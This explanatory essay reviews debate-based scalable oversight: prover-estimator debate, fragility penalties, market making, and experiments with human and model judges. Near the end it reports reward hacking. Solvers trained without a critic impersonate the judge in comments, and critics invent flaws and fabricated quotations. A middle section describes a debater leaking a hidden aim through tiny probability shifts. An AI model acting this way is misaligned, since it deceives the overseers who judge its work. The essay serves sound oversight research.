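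Suppose a number is the product of two different, very large primes. Both sides can quickly show that the number isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest side says the number is prime. It divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of these ten claims is false. The honest side can only guess which, and the dishonest side then divides the chosen interval into ten again. After six rounds, the honest side has a one-in-a-million chance of having picked the interval containing the factor every time.

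An objector in this position is certain that the answer is wrong but expects to lose almost her full stake if she says so. She is like the reviewer in Bottman and Oblomkov's setting who has noticed a bug but can't produce an input that makes the code fail. The same difficulty can arise in software without any mathematics. For example, a change that puts all of a program's logic into one enormous function probably contains bugs, but even its author may not know where they are.

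A judge can't simply side with an objector who says a long argument must have a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest objector could say the same of a sound one. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a side that admits ignorance and shows that the ignorance is justified, but they warned that debate becomes useless if admitting ignorance always wins.

### Betting on where the flaw might be

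In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) remove the objector's need to find the flaw. One side, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, only says how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it disputes and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and a human judges the last one.

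In a round with *k* rounds left after it, the prover receives

*a*(*v* − *p*) / *ρ*^*k*,

and the estimator loses the same amount. Here *p* is the probability that the estimator gave to the current claim. The prover sets *a* to 1 if it says *p* is too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. In the last round, *v* is the judge's verdict, 1 for true and 0 for false. In earlier rounds, *v* is a random draw based on the estimator's new probabilities for the subclaims, so the prover can profit if these contradict *p*. The number *ρ* describes how fragile the argument is.

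Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, and neither side knows which one is false. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. Saying that 90% is too high also averages zero. Under the older rules, the honest side had to pick the false subclaim, so it would have been wrong nine times out of ten.

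The rules must also protect an honest prover from an estimator who doubts everything. Suppose the main claim needs ten subclaims, all of which are true. The estimator can give the main claim a probability of only 10% and still give each subclaim 91%, by spreading the missing 90% evenly across them. This divides a 90-point lie about the main claim into ten 9-point lies, and another round of splitting could shrink each one to less than one percentage point.

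Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest prover's argument to be stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an *ε* probability of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a *ρε* probability of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of studies find a drug effective, and the conclusion is that most do. At least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to change that conclusion, so *ρ* is 4. An estimator that lies about the conclusion's probability by 90 percentage points must therefore be wrong about some study's probability by at least 22.5 points. The stakes also grow by a factor of *ρ* each round, so an honest prover gains more when the lie is exposed than it lost earlier.

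An honest prover with a stable argument earns at least 1/*ρ*^(*d* + 1) on average, where *d* is the number of times the argument splits. A prover earns close to zero on average for wrong answers, whether or not its arguments are stable. If *ρ* is 4 and *d* is 5, the honest prover's guaranteed average reward is only 1/4,096.

The estimator's reward for justified doubt can be just as small. Before the first round, the prover receives 1/*ρ*^(*d* + 1) with the probability that the estimator assigns to its answer. An estimator who assigns a false claim a probability of 10% instead of 90% saves less than 0.0002 at this step.

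The estimator may also need a lot of computation, because the proof's limit on it includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. It also requires training in which the estimator adapts to whatever strategy the prover has chosen. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

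### Objections from the forum

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explained the method in *Prover-Estimator Debate* on the AI Alignment Forum. Barnes praised the technical work there but doubted that it resolved the problem she had described. The rules can safely reject obfuscated arguments, but they also reject honest arguments that look equally fragile. Barnes wanted rules that could distinguish between the two when the debaters themselves would quickly notice a false part. Irving agreed that the result shouldn't greatly change people's views on whether obfuscation is a problem.

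Barnes also objected that stability excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right. The corrected definition only partly answers this objection. If a conclusion needs all *q* subclaims to be true, *ρ* equals *q* and the theorem applies, but training needs about *q*^*d* debates, as many as there are elementary steps in the full argument.

Brown-Cohen and Irving show that stable arguments exist when there is enough independent evidence for the truth. A judge may not be able to tell whether the evidence is independent, because ten tests that all rely on the same faulty assumption might look like ten separate reasons to trust a program.

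The commenter Gurkenglas asked what happens when the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the two sides should be the same model or similar ones, and that the guarantee fails if the prover is much stronger. An estimator that alone knows of a flaw is better off because it can give the flawed subclaim a low probability, and a prover that disputes this loses when the judge sees the flaw.

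Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked about judges with a consistent bias, such as always rating negative-sounding claims as improbable. The prover writes the subclaims, so it can word them to exploit the bias. Irving agreed that this is a big issue. If people would reach the wrong conclusion even after examining every part of an argument, a faster way of examining it won't help. He added that safety research is a particular worry, because people like to be optimistic that new safety schemes will work.

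### Penalising fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, October 2026) presents a simpler method. One side splits its claim into subclaims and states which are true. The opponent can then win at once by showing that the argument is too fragile, or choose a subclaim to pursue.

In one example, a researcher wants to know whether most published papers support a statistical assumption. Suppose the first side says that 66 of 99 papers do. If most actually don't, at least 17 of those 66 claims are false, and an opponent who picks one at random has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false one. If the first side instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, one false claim is enough to change the result. The opponent might have to check all 50 to find it, so the opponent can reject the argument as too fragile.

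The measure of fragility, fractional block sensitivity, is the same *ρ* as before. An opponent who picks subclaims with the right probabilities has at least a 1/*ρ* chance of following a lie at each step. If *ρ* is 4 and the argument splits three times, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching the lie, and 200 debates have about a 96% chance. Each debate needs one human judgement, so 200 debates need 200 judgements, whereas checking everything would take about 970,000 if every claim had 99 subclaims.

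Honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, and this guarantee holds for every question, not just on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no rules can do substantially better if they treat human judgement as a black box that only answers questions.

The opponent doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, so the method can expose a flaw that no reviewer has noticed. But a reviewer who does know can pick the false subclaim and win the first debate, instead of winning one debate in 64. Letting the opponent pick doesn't endanger an honest first side, which can always win whichever subclaim the opponent chooses.

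The measure also favours someone who reports a specific flaw. If a program has 99 necessary parts, the claim that all of them work has a *ρ* of 99, because any one failure would make it false. If the objector says that exactly one part fails and names it, the claim that at least one part fails has a *ρ* of only 1, because it depends on a single subclaim that the judge can check. However, a sound program or proof may be hard to defend, because its author needs several independent reasons to believe it, such as overlapping tests, and may not have them.

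### Winning honestly with a hidden aim

A side can win with accurate statements and still mislead the judge about something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. One side correctly argues that it is, but chooses evidence that subtly suggests the cause was neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict but may also form a belief about the cause, which nobody debated. An objector could likewise report a real flaw in a program and choose her examples to make a rival team look careless.

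Holland and colleagues analyse a debater who shifts each reported probability slightly, in a direction that depends on a hidden fact, in the version of doubly-efficient debate for uncertain judgements. If the shift is below 1/(16*d*), where *d* is now 150 times *K*, it hardly affects the debater's chance of winning. Over *T* rounds, however, the information about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to *T* times the square of the shift, until the transcript reveals most of it. With *K* at 1, the limit is about 0.0004, so a shift that small would probably take millions of rounds to reveal much. The result shows that such a channel exists in theory, but it is not evidence that real debaters use it.

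As a partial remedy, the opponent can challenge a consistent bias over the last *W* rounds as well as a single large error. This catches shifts of at least 1/(*d*√*W*). To catch a shift at the limit just described, the judge would have to examine 256 rounds, which would use up some of the time that debate saves. The remedy also addresses only a steady bias in one direction, so it wouldn't stop the bridge debater from choosing among equally accurate pieces of evidence.

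### Paying for a changed prediction

Evan Hubinger's 2020 proposal, *AI safety via market making*, replaces the two opposing sides with a predictor and an adversary. The predictor is a model that forecasts the judge's final view on a question. The adversary, a second model, writes a message meant to move the judge's view as far as possible from that forecast. The judge reads the message, the predictor makes a new forecast, and the process repeats until the judge stops changing their mind. The adversary gets more reward the further it moves the forecast.

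*From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies the idea to groups of language models. Each agent tries to do well only on its current step, which is intended to give it less reason to scheme over the long term.

The table compares what an objector gains under three rules by reporting a flaw she is certain of. For the obvious flaw, 80% of her peers object, and the predictor already forecasts that the judge will be 70% sure of it. For the subtle flaw, 5% of her peers object and the forecast is 10%. In both cases, her evidence raises the forecast to 80%, and the judge would side with her in a debate 80% of the time.

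| Rule | Gain from reporting an obvious flaw | Gain from reporting a subtle flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 0.60 | −0.90 |
| Debate | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Market making | 0.10 | 0.70 |

Market making rewards the objector most for evidence that nobody expected, so it is the only one of the three that favours the subtle flaw. But it rewards persuasion, so an invented flaw that raises the forecast to 80% also scores 0.70. A good predictor should limit this, because if it predicts that a later message will expose the invention, its forecast will barely move.

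The adversary may also be able to earn rewards by releasing true information slowly. Suppose the question is how many of a thousand coins landed heads, and the judge counts each unseen coin as half a head. An adversary that reveals one random coin per round moves the judge's estimate by half a head each time. It can keep earning rewards this way, so training may never settle on a predictor that gives the right answer immediately.

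It is also disputed whether market making can handle arguments as long as debate can. In the example of the eight payments, the judge of a debate only needs to check the one invoice the debaters disagree about. A judge without an opposing side would seem to need all eight. The adversary could shorten the argument by citing the predictor's own answers for the two halves, so that the judge only has to add two numbers. But nobody would have checked those answers, and they can be circular. If the predictor wrongly believes that 2 + 5 = 8 and that 8 − 5 = 2, each mistake appears to confirm the other. In a debate, the opponent could point out the circle if it is short enough to fit in the transcript.

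## Whether debate leads judges to accept correct objections

Every version of debate relies on a judge who sides with the truth more often than not. Two 2024 papers tested this with language models as the debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues), models debated questions about a story that the judge couldn't read, and judges did better after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues) added tasks such as mathematics and code, where the judge could see the whole problem, and found smaller gains. As *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes, debate's advantage also shrinks when judges can read the story, so some of the early success probably came from debaters quoting passages that the judge lacked. An objector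 to a software change can't gain this advantage if the overseer can read the code too.

Studies usually compare debate with a single adviser who argues for an answer the researchers assign, which is wrong half the time. This comparison also favours debate. If judges do better with debate, that shows only that hearing both sides is better than sometimes hearing just the wrong one.

In many of these experiments, the researchers assign each debater a side. They can then measure whether a judge believes a correct objector, but not whether someone who noticed a flaw would choose to raise it, because an assigned debater has to speak.

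### Scoring the advantage of truth

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that the judge's accuracy is a poor way to compare oversight methods. Suppose a judge believes whatever an AI system tells her. If the system is right 90% of the time, so is the judge, yet the system would lose nothing by lying. Their measure, the agent score difference described earlier, is zero for this judge because she believes a lying system as readily as a truthful one.

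The logarithmic version of the measure becomes infinite if a judge gives the true answer a probability of zero, so the experiment used squared errors instead. On this scale, 2 means the judge always sides with the truth, and −2 means the judge always sides with the lie. Models, some with a calculator, argued for the right or the wrong answer to 100 grade-school mathematics problems. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model.

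| What the judge hears | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.24 |
| One argument for one side | 1.23 |
| One adviser, whom the judge can question | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| A debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |

If the debaters speak at the same time, the judge reads the same transcript whichever one is honest, so her probabilities for the two answers add up to 1. A score of 1.42 then means she gives the true answer an average probability of 86%. Without help, she gives it 81%.

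Debate helped modestly, while talking to a single adviser did a lot of harm. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think talking to the adviser made the judge easier to manipulate.

Debaters arguing for the correct answer had a larger advantage when the models were more persuasive, which is encouraging for the future. But the models in this experiment lied because the researchers told them to, and a model that had learned to deceive might lie more convincingly. The score is also an average, so it could be high even if a dangerous lie occasionally wins.

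### People who already have an opinion

A judge who has read the work, or knows that eight reviewers approved it, already has an opinion when she hears the objection. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested judges with strong prior beliefs. Their 68 participants, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, judged 121 claims about the disease, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. They judged each claim before and after a three-round exchange with GPT-4o, which acted either as one adviser arguing a randomly assigned side or as two debaters.

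Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while the single adviser lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate's advantage was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views. For sceptics it was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

We can apply these results to objections by treating the judge's first answer as her initial opinion of a piece of work, and the side that contradicts it as the objector. The table shows how often correct objections changed wrong first answers, and how often false objections changed right ones, among judges with mainstream views.

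| Who speaks | Wrong first answers changed | Right first answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Only an adviser who contradicts the judge | 31 of 40 (78%) | 46 of 76 (61%) |
| Two debaters | 36 of 83 (43%) | 20 of 149 (13%) |

Judges accepted correct objections less often when someone argued against them, but the drop was much larger for false objections. A single adviser was only 1.3 times as likely to change the judge's mind when it was right as when it was wrong, compared with 3.2 times for the side contradicting the judge in a debate.

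This difference affects how large a reward an overseer can safely offer. Under the rule given earlier for objections that no program can check, the reward for an upheld objection would have to be 1.3 to 1.7 times the reward for approval with the single adviser's success rates, and 2.3 to 7.5 times with the debaters' rates. Debate would require a larger reward for objecting but leave much more room for error in setting it. These figures are only illustrative, since they come from claims about COVID-19 and from debaters with assigned sides.

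The sceptics gained less from debate, perhaps because they were already harder to mislead without it. When a single adviser contradicted them, they changed 72% of their wrong answers and 39% of their right ones.

Rahman and colleagues also tested GPT-4o as a judge. When given personas that imitated the participants' backgrounds and beliefs, it was right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 69.8% without a persona. They also used AI judges for a set of climate claims, but their findings about people concern only COVID-19.

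Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose topics on which most people have weaker opinions, such as mirror-image molecules and the history of supersonic airliners. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 was assigned to argue for a true statement and another for a false one. Among the 92 people who judged a debate on the statement they had first assessed, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among 80 people who questioned a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

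The evidence that debate is better than one adviser is weaker than these changes suggest. The two groups' final scores differ by only 9 points, which could easily be chance in groups of this size. The debate group also started lower, so it had more room to improve.

### Weaker models as judges

Carro and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI judges, which read each debate in both orders. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 also did worse after questioning a single adviser, so the problem wasn't specific to debate.

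The table separates the two kinds of change for people and for these models. The first row covers advisers on either side, so it isn't directly comparable with the figures for advisers who contradicted the judge.

| Judge | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| People, one adviser | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| People, debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
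| GPT-5.2, debate | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) |
| GPT-4o, debate | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |

People corrected about as many wrong answers with one adviser as with a debate, but they abandoned far fewer right ones after a debate. As in the COVID-19 study, debate helped people mainly by protecting them from false arguments.

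All the AI judges were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. But most of their first answers were right, so even a small chance of abandoning a right answer could cancel the benefit of correcting wrong ones. Carro and colleagues think debate had less to add because the models already knew many of the facts from training.

To create judges who start out wrong, the researchers put a false general belief into the models' instructions, for example that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after a debate but rose from 11% to 21% with a single adviser. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4% to 20% after a debate. The researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if they heard strong reasons, so these results may partly reflect how each model handled the conflicting instructions.

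Small open-weight models were very sensitive to the order of the arguments. With no assigned belief, Llama-3.1-8B was right 83% of the time when the correct side's argument came first and 42% when it came second. For Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 68% and 27%. An objector normally replies to work someone else has presented, so her argument would usually come second. An overseer using such a judge should therefore have it read the arguments in both orders, although a judge is of little use if its verdict depends on the order.

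Several human judges did better than one. The researchers grouped participants who had read the same debate into threes, and the majority was right 62.5% of the time after the debate, up from 43.1% before it. In a separate condition, discussing the debate with other participants gave no additional benefit. Voting did not significantly improve the results of panels of three or seven AI judges, perhaps because their errors were correlated.

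### Critics who can agree or object

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, lets the critic choose its own side. A strong model answers a programming or logic problem and defends its answer. A second copy of the model, the critic, agrees or objects and gives its reasons. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct. The paper compares this setup with one in which the judge is given only the first model's defense of its answer. This is a fairer baseline than an adviser that has to argue for a wrong answer half the time.

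This design is closer to real reviewing, but it still doesn't test the effect of rewards. The critics received no reward for either choice, so they had no reason to withhold an unpopular objection.

The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, the average of one score for identifying right answers and another for identifying wrong ones. Each score is

2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

where *P* is the share of answers the judge put in the category that belong there, and *R* is the share of answers belonging there that the judge found. A judge who accepts everything scores zero for wrong answers, however rare they are.

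| Debater and judge | Debate's gain in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checked the work: one adviser / debate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (logic) | +15.7 | 100% / 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | +14.0 | 88% / 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | +14.0 | 99% / 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | +1.4 | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | −0.2 | 67% / 53% |

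The three pairs that gained differ from the two that didn't in two ways. The first is that their critics were clearly better than their judges at telling right answers from wrong ones. With the critic's input, these judges scored within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1, which suggests that they adopted most of the critic's assessments, probably including some of its mistakes. All the critics were better at checking answers than at solving the problems themselves, but in the last two pairs, the judge was about as good at checking as the critic, so the critic had little to add.

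The other is whether the judge checked the critic's claims. The table's last column covers a sample of correct verdicts. In the successful pairs, the judge nearly always did its own checking. In the other two, it checked less after a critic's argument and often just summarised the two positions.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal about the same experiments, gives an example of each. One programming problem asked for a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The program checked whether *s* was large enough but set the minimum too low. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that the sum is always at least 2*n* − 1, and gave *n* = *s* = 3 as a counterexample, since the smallest possible sum is then 5 and no such tree exists. The judge confirmed this and rejected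 the program.

In the other example, a program failed when its input was zero, and the critic correctly objected. The judge confidently dismissed the objection, claiming that the code handled zero as a special case, which it did not. Good evidence therefore doesn't guarantee that a weak judge will accept an objection, even when checking it takes one line of arithmetic. An overseer could avoid this failure by running the code on that input.

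The explanation is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs. The three pairs that gained were also the most capable, so some other ability could be responsible.

### Which errors the critics prevented

In the three successful pairs, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers after a debate than after hearing one adviser, and rejected right answers about as often in both cases. Debate therefore led them to uphold more correct objections without upholding noticeably more false ones. This was partly because the critics seldom invented flaws. Most of their mistakes were failures to object. A critic paid for objecting might behave differently.

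The results are more mixed when the critic's first message is compared with no advocacy, where judges saw only the answer. The next table shows how the message changed the share of answers that judges accepted.

| Debater and judge | Right answers accepted (points) | Wrong answers accepted (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +33.3 | +8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +12.3 | −20.5 |
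| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +1.8 | −35.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +0.9 | +4.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | +3.4 | −0.6 |

For the Qwen3.5-122B and Gemini pairs, the critic mainly helped the judge reject wrong answers. Opus 4.5 rejected too many right answers when it judged alone, and the critic mainly helped by agreeing with right answers. Opus 4.5 therefore provides the weakest evidence that judges accept correct objections, even though it had the largest gain in macro-F1.

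The first message accounted for almost all of the benefit. In the successful pairs, judges that saw only this message agreed with judges that saw the whole debate on 94% to 99% of verdicts. An overseer who can't run a full debate could therefore ask for one independent critique. Adding a second adviser that defends its own answer instead made no significant difference for one Qwen pair and lowered the score for the other.

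A critic also helps a stronger judge less. When Qwen3.5-122B replaced Qwen3.5-35B as judge of the same programs, macro-F1 with one adviser rose from 69.2 to 80.5, while macro-F1 after a debate stayed at about 83, so debate's lead fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. With the original judge, the lead fell to 7.3 points when the researchers removed instructions to be sceptical of the adviser. Those instructions had led the judge to reject too many right answers, so the 14.0-point lead overstates the critic's contribution.

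### When training rewards the critic for winning

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The model played both the solver and the critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the remaining share.

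Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training with the answer key reached 77.3%. An overseer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so this stability is probably more valuable than the 2 extra points.

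The critics earned reward for votes against a solution, whether or not it was wrong. Conceding that a correct solution was right earned almost nothing, while inventing a flaw that won one vote out of eight earned 0.125. The critics often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. They learned to point out real gaps in the reasoning, but also to quibble over the wording of problems, though the quibbles rarely won a majority of votes.

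In preliminary experiments without a length limit, critics wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues prevented this with limits of 50 to 150 words, which left less room to explain a subtle flaw. They also tried allowing draws, which could reduce the penalty for a critic who concedes, but the results were no better than training without a critic.

When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, the critics began inventing quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed the quotations were real. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and the solver more accurate. Rebuttals may have mattered here, unlike in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, because these critics had learned to bluff and the solver could expose their bluffs.

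Two further experiments tested separately whether critics could learn to recognise wrong solutions and whether they could learn to convince the judge. In the first, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to reward critics for classifying solutions correctly, and the critics learned to do this well. In the second, they rewarded critics for leading the judge to the correct verdict, and the critics improved slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdict was too hard to change or its votes too noisy. A critic in this position could correctly identify a flaw and still expect the judge to reject the objection.

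The task may also have been harder because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right. A solution with a faulty step can still end in the right answer, so a judge who accepted that a step was wrong still had to solve the problem to reach a verdict. An overseer who wants to reward correct objections should probably ask the judge to rule on the disputed step instead. Nie and colleagues tried this on mathematical proofs and found it much easier.
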